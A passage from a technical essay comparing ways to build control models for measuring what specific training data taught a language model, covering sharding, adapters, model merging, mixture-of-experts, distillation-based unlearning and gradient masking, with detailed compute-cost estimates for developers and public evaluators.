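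Sorting also concentrates the target data in the exposed model's training text. With 20 equal shards, the target makes up 20 times as large a share of that text as it would in ordinary training. Gu and colleagues found that raising such a share can take a model from learning almost none of a set of facts to learning most of them. The exposed model may therefore know things that an ordinary model trained on the same documents would not.

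The developer has to identify the subject before training begins. At that point the developer could also filter the data out, so sharding is the better choice only if the developer wants to use the data and be able to remove it later. If a subject becomes a concern only after the release, its documents will already be scattered across the shards.

### Why developers rarely train language models this way

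Dividing the data makes each model weaker. In the usual formula for loss, the term that depends on the number of tokens D is b/D^β. Cutting the tokens 20-fold multiplies this term by 20^β, or about 2.5 if β is 0.3. Combining the models recovers some of the lost performance, but if a conclusion requires one fact from each of two shards, no single model has both facts. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) similarly objects that models with no shared parameters cannot acquire general abilities that span the whole training set.

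Measurements of how the number of shards affects accuracy come from small classifiers. Bourtoule and colleagues found that using over 20 shards lowered accuracy by more than 5 points, even on simple tasks. In *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics*, Tavory, Gade and colleagues (2026) compared their own deletion method with SISA on 15 datasets. They used only five shards, which they judged best for SISA's accuracy because more shards leave each model with less data. Their shard models had at most one hidden layer, so the results are a poor guide to how much accuracy a language model would lose.

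Running the models is also expensive. To generate text, the developer would have to run every shard's model and average their probabilities for each token, so 20 shards would take 20 times the computation. For a widely used product, this added expense would soon matter more than the cost of deletions.

*DP2Unlearning* (Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues, 2025) lists the memory needed for checkpoints among the reasons SISA is impractical for language models. Storage is probably the smallest of these problems. Twenty shards with 10 checkpoints each, at about 14 terabytes per checkpoint, would take up 2.9 petabytes. Storing them at the lowest cloud price that Bourtoule and colleagues quoted in 2019 would cost about $66,000 a month, which is small compared with the training bill.

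The developer has to choose sharding before training. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) points out that schemes based on shards or checkpoints are impractical for a model that has already been trained, which rules them out for nearly every model now in use.

Starting every shard from the same pretrained model recovers much of the lost accuracy. Bourtoule and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet and then fine-tuned copies of it on 10 shards of another dataset. With this shared start, sharding reduced accuracy by about 4 points, or by less than 1 point when the correct label only had to be among the top five guesses. The versions of sharding meant for language models all start from a shared pretrained model, so a deletion removes only what the model learned after the shared stage, and the evaluator still has to find out what the shared model had already learned.

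### Adapters that can be switched off

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains on top of a finished model, whose own weights stay frozen. In a common type called LoRA, a layer with the weight matrix W₀ uses

W = W₀ + XᵀY

where X and Y have far fewer entries than W₀. Setting X or Y to zero restores the original layer exactly.

*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) uses this property in a method called S3T, which divides each shard of the fine-tuning data into slices. The adapter in the model's last layer trains on slice 1, the adapter in the layer before it trains on slices 1 and 2, and so on. If the developer has to delete data from slice 3, they switch off the third adapter and all later ones. The first two weren't trained on slice 3, so the model can stay in use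 without retraining.

A deletion from slice 1 would disable every adapter, so the developer trains several sets of adapters with the slices in different orders. With four slices, the orders could be 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the 2-3-4-1 set still has three working adapters. With 5 shards, 32 slices and 8 orders, the system could handle 1.6 times as many deletions as SISA before it needed retraining from scratch. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues show that using more orders than slices does not further increase the number of deletions the system can handle.

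The largest model fine-tuned in the S3T experiments was Llama 2 13B, which was trained on a set of instructions and answers. It scored 51.6 percent on MMLU, compared with 51.8 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 50.5 percent before fine-tuning. The adapters therefore did no harm, but neither kind of fine-tuning added much knowledge, so the result is weak evidence that a model trained with S3T could hold a large body of specialist facts. The tests of accuracy after deletions used image classifiers.

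S3T exactly removes the influence of the deleted fine-tuning data, along with whatever the later adapters learned from other slices. Everything the model learned in pretraining remains, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues explicitly assume that no one will ask to delete pretraining data. The method could provide a control for a set of laboratory protocols that first appeared in the fine-tuning data, but not for a subject covered in the base model's web pretraining data.

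### Merged models that allow subtraction

Serving many separate models is expensive, so Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, combine them into one. They fine-tune a separate copy of a base model, with weights θ₀, on each of T sets of data, such as the posts of different users. If θᵢ is the result for set i, the merged model is

θ = θ₀ + Σ(θᵢ − θ₀)

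The developer removes set i by subtracting θᵢ − θ₀ from the merged weights. This leaves exactly the merged model of the other sets, because the developer added that same change when merging. Rezaei and colleagues also subtract a change in weights, but their model was trained on all the data together, so they have to estimate the change the data caused.

Keeping all the changes would take too much storage, so the developer discards them and repeats the fine-tuning on set i when a request arrives. The repeated run must produce identical weights, which requires the same data, seeds, software and hardware. A developer that has already deleted the data therefore can no longer remove its influence.

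Simple merging lowers accuracy, and the drop grows with the number of models. Kuo and colleagues recover much of the lost accuracy with masks, which record which weights to use for each set of data. Earlier kinds of mask depended on the merged model, so a single deletion meant recomputing every mask. They instead choose at random, before training, whether each weight may only rise or only fall, so that each mask depends only on its own data. With 500 sets, deletions under their method took 250 times less compute than fine-tuning one model again on the remaining data.

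Kuo and colleagues merged up to 2,500 models, with base models of 700 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Each mask takes 1/32 of the storage of a full model, so 2,500 masks take about as much as 78 full models. If a subject's documents are scattered across the 2,500 sets, the developer has to repeat the fine-tuning for every set that contains one, as with random shards. They also state that the method cannot exactly remove data from the pretrained base model, because that model was trained by a different procedure.

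### Experts that can be left out

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) isolated much larger bodies of text. It used a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer has several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a router chooses which experts process each token. Developers normally train all the experts together. Shi and colleagues first trained an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens of public web text. They then trained a separate expert on each of seven collections, including news, computer code, mathematics and academic papers, for 50 billion tokens each.

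Each expert was trained alongside the public model, whose weights stayed frozen, so it learned to work in combination with that model and, indirectly, with the other experts. In a smaller version with four experts, skipping this step lowered the average test score from 46.7 to 38.8. Each expert also has its own row of weights in the router, so the developer can remove a collection by deleting its expert and that row, with no further training.

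The full system has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for any token. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. The four-expert version, with experts trained in isolation, scored 47.8. An ordinary mixture trained on all the data together, with twice the compute, scored 51.5, but it scored 46.3 when given half the data and the same compute as the four-expert version.

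Removing the news expert made the system worse at writing news but hardly affected unrelated tasks. Shi and colleagues also tested whether the models could complete 10,000 mathematical documents from their first 32 tokens. The system with the mathematics expert reproduced 0.7 percent of them almost exactly. The public model, which had not trained on the mathematics collection, reproduced 0.1 percent, apparently because some openings largely determine what follows.

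With such a system, an evaluator can compare the full-size model with and without an expert, using almost no extra compute. But the two versions differ by the expert's whole training collection, and the dangerous papers might be a tiny part of it. The developer could instead train a replacement expert on the same collection minus the target papers and swap it in. For FlexOlmo, this would mean training on another 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the number used for the public model.

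Leaving out an expert removes everything it learned from its collection, but the public model may hold similar knowledge. Shi and colleagues used classifiers to remove news and creative writing from the public text, but anything the classifiers missed is still in the shared weights. In an optional last step, they adjusted the router using the public documents that most resembled each closed collection. The public model had already trained on any close matches. Because this step adjusts all the router's rows together, using documents selected by comparison with the closed collections, a slight trace of a removed collection could remain. A strict control should omit this step, which raised the average score only from 51.3 to 52.4.

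By late 2026, FlexOlmo was still the largest of these systems. In a further test, Shi and colleagues added experts for mathematics and code to a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens. Training that base model took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1/3,000 of the reference run's compute. The two experts together trained on 100 billion tokens, about 2.5 percent as many as the base. The base scored 17.4 on mathematics before any experts were added, compared with about 8 for the public model in the main experiment, so leaving out the mathematics expert would still leave a model that had learned some mathematics.

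## Retraining part of the weights

FlexOlmo and the other sharded systems train parts of a model separately to keep the target data out of most of the weights. A developer can also train one model on all the data and remove the target knowledge through distillation or gradient masking. With distillation, the developer suppresses the knowledge in the finished model, then trains a fresh or damaged copy to imitate it. With gradient masking, the developer confines what the model learns from the target data to a few weights and later deletes those weights. Both methods aim to match retraining with less compute, but they start from a model that has processed the target data.

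### Same outputs, different weights

Most unlearning methods train a finished model to respond as a never-exposed model would. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested what happens when this training fully succeeds. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a control on the English alone. They then trained the first model to copy the control's next-token probabilities on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs hardly differed. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the first model learned it much faster than the control.

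They also trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the same control, and it learned Korean at about the control's speed. Models of 300 million parameters gave the same result when the target was multiplication and division. The imitator that started from the old weights evidently still held the knowledge in them, although its outputs did not show it. An evaluator therefore can't accept a substitute control just because it answers questions as a model never exposed to the data would.

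### Distilling a suppressed model

A developer who needs a substitute has no model trained without the data, so Lee and colleagues used a suppressed model as the teacher. They applied one of three unlearning methods to the exposed model, using labels for less than 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, then trained a student with random starting weights on the suppressed model's outputs. The methods were MaxEnt, which pushes predictions on the target text toward random guessing; a version of gradient ascent that also preserves performance on other text; and RMU.

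The relearning test ran for 500 steps, on about 8 million tokens for Korean and 2 million for arithmetic. The researchers tried ten learning rates and reported the best score across them at each point. The suppressed teachers recovered the knowledge quickly. Their students took much longer, and some relearned almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data.

The result depended on the teacher. In arithmetic, the RMU teacher still solved 6.8 percent of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3 percent for the MaxEnt teacher, and the RMU teacher's student resisted relearning less well. A student can also pick up knowledge from a teacher's predictions on harmless text. Suppose a company has data centers in two cities, and the developer removes every sentence about one of them. When a sentence about the other stops just before the city's name, a teacher trained on text about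 both will still give each city some probability, and the student will learn both. The team saw a failure of this general kind in a small model whose ability to tell stories about trees they had suppressed, as its student easily relearned the ability.

### How UNDO works

Distilling into random weights means training a whole new model. Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) to reuse part of the old one. It has three steps:

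1. Suppress the target knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method, which gives the weights θ_suppressed.
2. Copy the suppressed model and damage the copy by shrinking all its weights and adding random noise N:

   θ_perturbed = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

3. Train the damaged copy to match the suppressed model's outputs until it regains at least 95 percent of that model's performance on the knowledge to be kept, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

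The setting α runs from 0, which leaves the weights unchanged, to 1, which erases them. A higher α destroys more of the hidden knowledge, but also more of everything else, so the repair takes longer. The noise scale β mattered much less than α.

The researchers scored robustness on a scale where 0 is the suppressed model and 1 is a model trained on filtered data. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the compute spent on repair. For arithmetic, only α values of 0.55 or more made a meaningful difference. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the filtered model with 60 to 80 percent of the compute.

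That percentage counts training steps. In each step the teacher also processes the text, which adds two operations per parameter and token to the student's six. If the two models are the same size and the batches are equal, 60 to 80 percent of the steps takes 80 to 107 percent of the operations of full retraining. For the reference run, this would be 4 to 5.3 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with 5 × 10^26 for a true never-exposed control. At that setting, the method mainly reduces the work of labeling, because the developer needs only a small sample of target documents instead of a filter for the whole training set.

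Lower settings take less compute but worked poorly on a larger model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model trained on 2 trillion tokens, but could distill on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015 percent as many. With α at 0.25, the model's MMLU score fell from 55 to 49 percent. At 0.6, the setting they had used for Korean and arithmetic, it fell to 25 percent, the same as guessing. The model treated at 0.25 relearned the WMDP material more slowly than models in which the material was merely suppressed, but other robust unlearning methods offered a similar trade-off. No filtered twin of Gemma exists, so nobody can tell how close the treated model came to one that had never seen the material.

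### Is the saving large enough?

In a forum discussion, one critic objected that UNDO needed about 30 percent of full retraining's compute to reach even half of the filtered model's robustness. The critic had hoped for nearly full robustness at 1 percent. For the reference run, 30 percent is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, not counting the teacher's share. That is a lot of compute for a model that would still relearn too quickly to serve as a control.

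The researchers replied that the percentages compared noise levels and were not a forecast for industry. They were surprised that full distillation had taken about as much compute as training on filtered data, and suspected that they had undertrained the original models or used poor distillation settings. Many developers already distill large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so the suppression step may account for nearly all the extra compute they would need.

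They also pointed out that revising a data filter takes a lot of compute, because a developer learns whether the filter worked only after training a model. The critic then conceded that a run with about 10 percent of the compute could be a good way to test a plan before a full distillation. That seems to me the best case for UNDO at frontier scale, though the arithmetic results suggest that a small trial could fail where a full run would succeed.

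### Masking the gradients

Gradient masking belongs to a family of methods called gradient routing, in which the type of text determines which weights the model updates. Shilov and colleagues tested a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). Before training, the developer sets aside a few attention heads and other units in every layer for the target subject. Training then treats each document according to its label:

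| Label | Set-aside weights while the model predicts | Weights that learn from the document |
|---|---|---|
| Target | On | Set-aside weights only |
| General | Off | All other weights |
| Uncertain | On | All weights |

After training, the developer zeroes the set-aside weights. The model can work without them because it was trained on general text with those weights off.

The uncertain category lets the method tolerate labeling errors. Once the set-aside weights start to specialize in the target subject, an unlabeled document on that subject mostly changes those weights rather than the rest. Shilov and colleagues call this absorption, and they confirmed it by measuring how strongly each kind of document changed each group of weights.

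### The Wikipedia experiment

For the main test, they trained models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. Biology articles made up 3.7 percent of the tokens. In each layer they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units. For comparison, they also trained models on filtered text. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, while the strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They trained all the models for the same number of steps.

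The table gives the compute penalty, which is how much less compute, in percent, an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A negative penalty means the method did better than ordinary training.

| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The paper also gives the last figure as 6 percent. The filtered models did better on general knowledge because other articles had replaced the deleted ones. The compute slowdown for learning biology was about 20-fold with the weak filter and about 100-fold with masking. The 100-fold figure, like Rathi and Radford's 7,000, lies beyond the range of the fitted models.

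Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it matched the ordinary model's loss on biology. The masked and strictly filtered models needed 350 steps, the weakly filtered one 325, and an ordinary model treated with RMU only 50. At 260,000 biology tokens per step, the masked model needed about two-thirds as much biology text as the training set contained. The masked model's biology loss fell faster at first than that of a weakly filtered model that was equally good at general knowledge, then followed the same path. The researchers take this as a sign that masking removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

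The masked model is a worse control. If the target data is the articles labeled as biology, the weakly filtered model is the never-exposed control, and the masked model has too little knowledge of biology. It was also much worse at medicine and chemistry. An evaluator who compared it with an ordinary model would blame the missing biology articles for gaps they hardly cause.

The masked run also produces a second model, the model before the developer deletes the set-aside weights. In the main experiment this model was poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85 percent, so it cannot stand in for an ordinary exposed twin. When the researchers enlarged the set-aside part and let biology text update some shared weights, the penalty fell to 30 percent before deletion and was 88 percent after deletion, compared with 95 percent for filtering. One run can therefore yield both a model with the knowledge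 and a model without much of it, but improving the model with the knowledge makes the other a worse control.

### Leakage and model size

To measure how much missed target text affects the weights that remain, Shilov and colleagues returned to the bilingual children's stories, with Spanish as the target. They left some Spanish stories unlabeled and recorded the masked model's loss on Spanish after deletion. They then found how many Spanish tokens an ordinary English model would have to train on to reach the same loss:

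leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens / unlabeled Spanish tokens

With 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens, the loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 0.7 percent. For a filter, leakage is 100 percent by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. At 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent as long as no more than 40 percent of the Spanish was unlabeled. Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

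If that trend continued, masking could give a better control than an imperfect filter. If a filter missed 140 million tokens of target text in the reference run, a masked model with 1 percent leakage would learn as much from them as an ordinary model learns from 1.4 million. But the trend covers an eightfold range of model sizes, and the reference model is almost 19,000 times larger than the largest one tested. Children's text in two languages is also easier to separate than a dangerous specialty and the science around it.

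### Larger tests in 2026

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to models of up to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small block of weights to each layer for every target subject. In their main experiment, they trained models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion general tokens and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. Deleting a subject's module gave nearly the same loss on that subject as training without its data, and about the same resistance to fine-tuning.

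Roland and colleagues tested GRAM at seven sizes, and it stayed close to models trained on filtered data at all of them. The gap between GRAM and ordinary models on the removed subjects widened with size, though the researchers caution that the larger models were still better at those subjects in absolute terms. They trained only one model per method at 2 billion parameters and above. The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model did unexpectedly well on virology, the subject it was supposed to keep, which they attribute to their training settings. A compute-optimal run at 5 billion parameters takes about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 170,000 times less than the reference run.

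GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had its labels removed. After deletion, GRAM's loss on the target subjects matched that of an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training. The figure was 85 percent for the filtered model, which had trained on the unlabeled target text as if it were general text.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* describes a way to isolate much smaller pieces of text, using a 1-billion-parameter model trained on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each article activates its own combination of 100 units from a pool of 8,000 in each layer, along with 500 units that all articles share. Switching off an article's combination removed facts found only in that article but left those that a retrained model could still infer, as a control should. In a separate test with the Harry Potter books, the model with the books' units switched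 off matched a retrained model in its loss on the books and in how quickly it relearned them. Slightly more knowledge leaked into the shared units when combinations overlapped more.

These methods have to be in place before training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied the masking rule to an already trained mixture-of-experts model and found that it kept new target data out of the original experts but did not change what those experts had already learned. Not all follow-ups use larger models. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) stays at 254 million parameters and uses masking for a different purpose, to vary how well a model separates two subjects.

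### Can a model derived from an exposed one serve as a control?

The distilled student learned everything from a teacher that had trained on the target data. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the student also trained on the Korean text itself, learning to copy the teacher's suppressed predictions. MaxEnt had raised the teacher's loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4, almost exactly what random guessing over the model's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would give. The student was therefore trained to predict Korean badly, unlike a model that never saw any. Using the student as a control to test whether suppression worked is also partly circular, because it learned from the suppressed model's outputs.

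In a masked model, the target data influences the remaining weights indirectly. The set-aside weights are active while the model trains on uncertain text, so what the remaining weights learn from that text depends on what the set-aside weights have already learned. In the Wikipedia experiment, 90 percent of the non-biology text counted as uncertain. GRAM also allows direct influence. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, the shared weights learned from about half of the target batches.

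A developer can keep the target data from affecting the shared weights by training them on general text alone, freezing them, and only then training an add-on with the target data. If the labels are right, the model with the add-on turned off has never been exposed to the target data. Roland and colleagues tested this with LoRA adapters and got results close to GRAM's when every document was correctly labeled, but no better than filtering when half the labels were missing. The developer has to choose between this method, which depends on correct labels, and GRAM, which tolerates bad labels but never produces a strictly unexposed model.

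A derived model can still be useful if the developer measures its error. The effect of the target data, Δ, splits into two parts:

Δ = [k(exposed) − k(derived)] + [k(derived) − k(never-exposed)]

The developer can measure the first bracket at frontier size. The second requires a true control, so the developer has to estimate it by training three small models at each of several sizes: an exposed model, a never-exposed model and a derived model.

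In the marine toxins example, suppose the exposed frontier model scores 88 percent and the derived one 73 percent. If the small derived models scored between 1 point below and 3 points above their never-exposed twins, with no trend across model sizes, the estimate for Δ is 14 to 18 points. This estimate still relies on extrapolation, but only of the derived model's error, not of the data's whole effect. The small models should also go through a relearning test, because Lee and colleagues' imitator would have passed any comparison of scores. Post-training could also change the derived model's error. Roland and colleagues do not yet know whether instruction tuning would preserve the separation or erode it.

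## What the controls cost and who could pay

Even a derived control needs small models that were never exposed to the data, to measure its error, so the price of training such models affects the cost of every method. Two of the projects described earlier published enough detail to calculate that price.

### What two projects used

O'Brien and colleagues put one full training run at 3.14 × 10^22 FLOP. The usual formula of six operations per parameter per token gives only 2.3 × 10^22, but they measured 8.32 operations. To save memory, their software discards most of the intermediate results of each forward pass and recalculates them later to compute the weight updates. This second forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token, and the team attributes the remaining 0.32 to other factors. Comparisons between runs should leave out the recalculation because it doesn't add to what the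 model learns, but it still uses paid chip time.

Each of their H100 chips performed 5.58 × 10^14 operations a second, or 56 percent of its peak. Excluding the recalculation, the useful rate was about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, which matches the 40 percent of peak assumed earlier for the reference run. A full run took 15,632 GPU-hours, or about five days on 128 chips. The team did all its pretraining under a contract worth $476,000. At $3 per GPU-hour, which is close to the current price, that would pay for about ten such runs.

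Building the most compute-intensive version of the filter and applying it to both training stages took 2.62 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.83 percent of the compute for a training run. About half of this went into generating synthetic data with a language model. But the filtering run occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half (2,880 GPU-hours), 18 percent of the time a training run took, so the chips evidently did little arithmetic for most of that period. Filtering work grows with the amount of text but not with the size of the model, so it matters less at the frontier. Filtering 70 trillion tokens at the same pace would take about 370,000 GPU-hours, roughly 0.1 percent of the reference run.

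Wei and colleagues trained the Hubble models on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. A 1-billion-parameter model took 1,130 GPU-hours for 100 billion tokens, and an 8-billion-parameter model took 7,620. Both figures work out to about 1.8 × 10^14 useful operations a second per GPU, a little under half the H100 rate.

The whole project used about 200,000 A100-hours. If training time is proportional to tokens, the eight main models took about 105,000 of those hours, and the other models and experiments took the rest. A similar project would probably need about twice the compute of its final runs. The figures below cover only the final runs.

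### Three pairs for the reference run

If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. A model a tenth as large trains on a tenth of the text and so takes a hundredth of the compute. Matched pairs at 1/10, 1/30 and 1/100 of the reference model's size would together take

2 × (1/100 + 1/900 + 1/10,000) = 2.2 percent

of the reference run, or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

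The examples here use a price of $3 per H100-hour to convert computing time into dollars. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a rental price of $2.95 on November 28. The index described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which combines prices from many cloud providers, stands at $2.82. In mid-October, actual rentals averaged $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

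| Size relative to the reference model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP for the pair | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 120 billion | 7 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.9 million | $20.8 million |
| 1/30 | 40 billion | 2.3 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | 770,000 | $2.3 million |
| 1/100 | 12 billion | 700 billion | 1.0 × 10^23 | 69,000 | $210,000 |
| All three | | | 1.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 million | $23 million |

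The dollar figures could easily be off by a third or more. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that on-demand chips were sold out at the time. More recently, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply. The three pairs would cost $13 million at $1.70 an hour and $27 million at $3.53. Newer chips don't necessarily save money. A B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, so it would have to train 3.2 times as fast as an H100 to break even.

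The table leaves out post-training, which both models in each pair need if the evaluator wants to compare finished assistants. It also leaves out the tests, which take little compute. Fine-tuning the 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens, the amount O'Brien and colleagues used in their relearning test, takes about 150 GPU-hours. Running it at ten learning rates would cost under $5,000 in total.

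The largest pair accounts for 89 percent of the cost, so it makes sense to train it last. If the filtered model at 1/30 of the reference size answers most of the target questions, a larger one will almost certainly do so too, and the developer can stop after spending $2.5 million. Adding pairs at 1/300 and 1/1,000 would cost only about $25,000 in total and give the developer more points for fitting a trend, provided the unfiltered models of those sizes learn the subject at all.

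A pair at one-third of the reference size would cost about $230 million, or 22 percent as much as the reference run. That is ten times the cost of the three smaller pairs combined, and the developer would still have to extrapolate across the remaining threefold difference in size.

### More subjects and more seeds

A developer worried about several subjects can compare each filtered model with the same unfiltered one. For d subjects and s random seeds, each size needs s × (1 + d) models, so the total is

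s × (1 + d) × 1.12 percent of the reference run

| Subjects | Seeds | Share of the reference run | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.2% | 7.8 million | $23 million |
| 3 | 1 | 4.5% | 16 million | $47 million |
| 1 | 3 | 6.7% | 23 million | $70 million |
| 3 | 3 | 13.5% | 47 million | $140 million |

Running extra seeds only at the two smaller sizes saves most of the extra expense. Three seeds each at 1/30 and 1/100, plus one at 1/10, would cost $28 million for one subject and $57 million for three. The developer must then assume that scores vary with the seed about as much at the largest size as at the smaller two. That seems reasonable if the variation is similar at both smaller sizes, but risky if it grows with size.

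### The four options side by side

The restart in this table begins 90 percent of the way through training. The last row is a single pair like those O'Brien and colleagues trained. All figures are for pretraining and assume six operations per parameter per token.

| Control | FLOP | Share of the reference run | H100-hours | Cost | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retrain | 5 × 10^26 | 100% | 347 million | $1.04 billion | The effect of the target data at full size, apart from variation between seeds |
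| Restart at 90 percent | 5 × 10^25 | 10% | 35 million | $104 million | The same, but only if all the target data came in the last tenth of training |
| Pairs at 1/10, 1/30 and 1/100 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.2% | 7.8 million | $23 million | How the effect changes with size, up to a tenth of full size |
| One pair of 6.9 billion parameters | 4.5 × 10^22 | 0.009% | 31,000 | $94,000 | Whether the filter and the test work at one small size |

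The checkpoint restart also needs a sham restart for comparison, which raises its cost to about $208 million, nine times that of the three pairs. If the target data arrived late in training, the restart may be worth the extra cost because its result applies directly to the full-size model.

The single pair costs about as much as a few months of a researcher's salary at a leading developer. It can reveal a broken filter or an impossible test, and it supplies the twins needed to calibrate a relearning test. But the reference model is about 175 times larger than the twins, and one pair can't show how the results change with model size.

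### What a developer could do cheaply

Wang and colleagues report that data teams at frontier companies routinely train small models to choose the training text. If such a team has already trained a suitable unfiltered series, it only needs to train the filtered half, and the three pairs cost about $12 million instead of $23 million.

The saving may be much smaller. Wang and colleagues describe a data team that compares datasets using fixed training settings, then hands the chosen dataset to a separate team, which tunes the settings for the large run. A matched pair should use the second team's settings, so the data team's models might not qualify. The small models in published work on choosing data also mostly have around 1 billion parameters or fewer. A developer that keeps only models of that size would save the few thousand dollars that the smallest models in the series cost, but would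 still pay for both models at 120 billion parameters.

Even the full $23 million is modest for these companies. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and $23 million is about a quarter of one percent of that. Anthropic's Indiana site could supply the computing for the three pairs in about 11 hours. The companies may find it harder to spare engineers to set up the runs than to spare the chips.

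Only the developer can provide the restart, because only the developer has the checkpoints, the optimizer states and the order of the training text. A hundred checkpoints of the reference model take up 1.4 petabytes. Storing them would cost roughly $32,000 a month at the 2019 cloud price that Bourtoule and colleagues quoted, while the restart itself would cost $104 million. If the developer deletes these files, it can replace the restart only with a $1 billion experiment.

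### What outside evaluators can afford

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the better-equipped public evaluators. Its researchers helped lead the work on *Deep Ignorance*, and in October 2026 it published an assessment of filtering in open protein models. In the *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the government promises AISI dedicated access to public computing but does not specify how much.

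The main public machine is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. AISI has already used it for a study of data poisoning with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, which the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* mentions. Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million GPU-hours a year. If a GH200 trains about as fast as an H100, the whole machine would need two months for the three pairs, nearly nine months for the restart and more than seven years for a full retrain.

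Nobody gets the whole machine for that long. Researchers apply for shares of the national resource through calls run by UKRI, the UK's public research funder, and Startup Networks' *AIRR compute opportunity AI open access* describes a call offering even larger shares. The table compares these shares with the controls, again treating all the chips as H100s.

| Compute for one project | GPU-hours | A control that fits |
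|---|---|---|
| UKRI, entry route | 10,000 | One pair like Hubble's, with 8 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens (6,900) |
| UKRI, middle route | 50,000 to 150,000 | The pair at 1/100 of the reference size (69,000) |
| UKRI, large route | 200,000 to 1,000,000 | The pair at 1/30 (770,000) |
| Startup Networks, open-access call | 50,000 to 1,400,000 | The pairs at 1/30 and 1/100 together (840,000) |

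The pair at 1/10 is out of reach because it needs 6.9 million GPU-hours, and the large UKRI route has 8 million for all its projects combined. Competition for these machines is also strong. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months for over 67 million GPU-hours, enough to fill Isambard-AI for about 17 months.

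Nonprofits and universities work on a similar scale to the smaller public projects. The $476,000 contract for *Deep Ignorance* would cover the cost of two pairs at 1/100 of the reference size, but only a fifth of the cost of the pair at 1/30. The Hubble team, from the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, had a dedicated cluster of 64 A100s, which would need about three years of continuous use to train the pair at 1/30.

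The gap between public computing and frontier training will probably widen. The UK plans to expand its national AI computing resource 20-fold between 2025 and 2030. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs are growing fivefold a year, which would amount to about 3,000-fold if that rate held over the same period. The cost of a pair at 1/10 of frontier size rises with the cost of frontier training, so a public institute that can't afford one now would fall further behind each year.

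Outsiders also lack the developer's text and code, which more chips would not give them. An institute that trains a pair of models on public web data can learn how filtering or a relearning test behaves in general, but it does not get a small copy of the frontier model in question. A company could reasonably object that its own data mix would have given a different result.

It might be better for the developer to run the training while the evaluator controls the parts the developer could skew in its own favor. Before training, the evaluator would choose the random seeds, supply some invented facts to plant in the training data, and write down which scores would count as failure. After training, the evaluator would test the models without knowing which one in each pair was trained on filtered data. The evaluator would then need only enough compute for fine-tuning, which public institutes have.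 It would still rely on the developer to use the agreed text, so it should be able to search the training data and replay a random sample of training steps.

### Existing duties and published pairs

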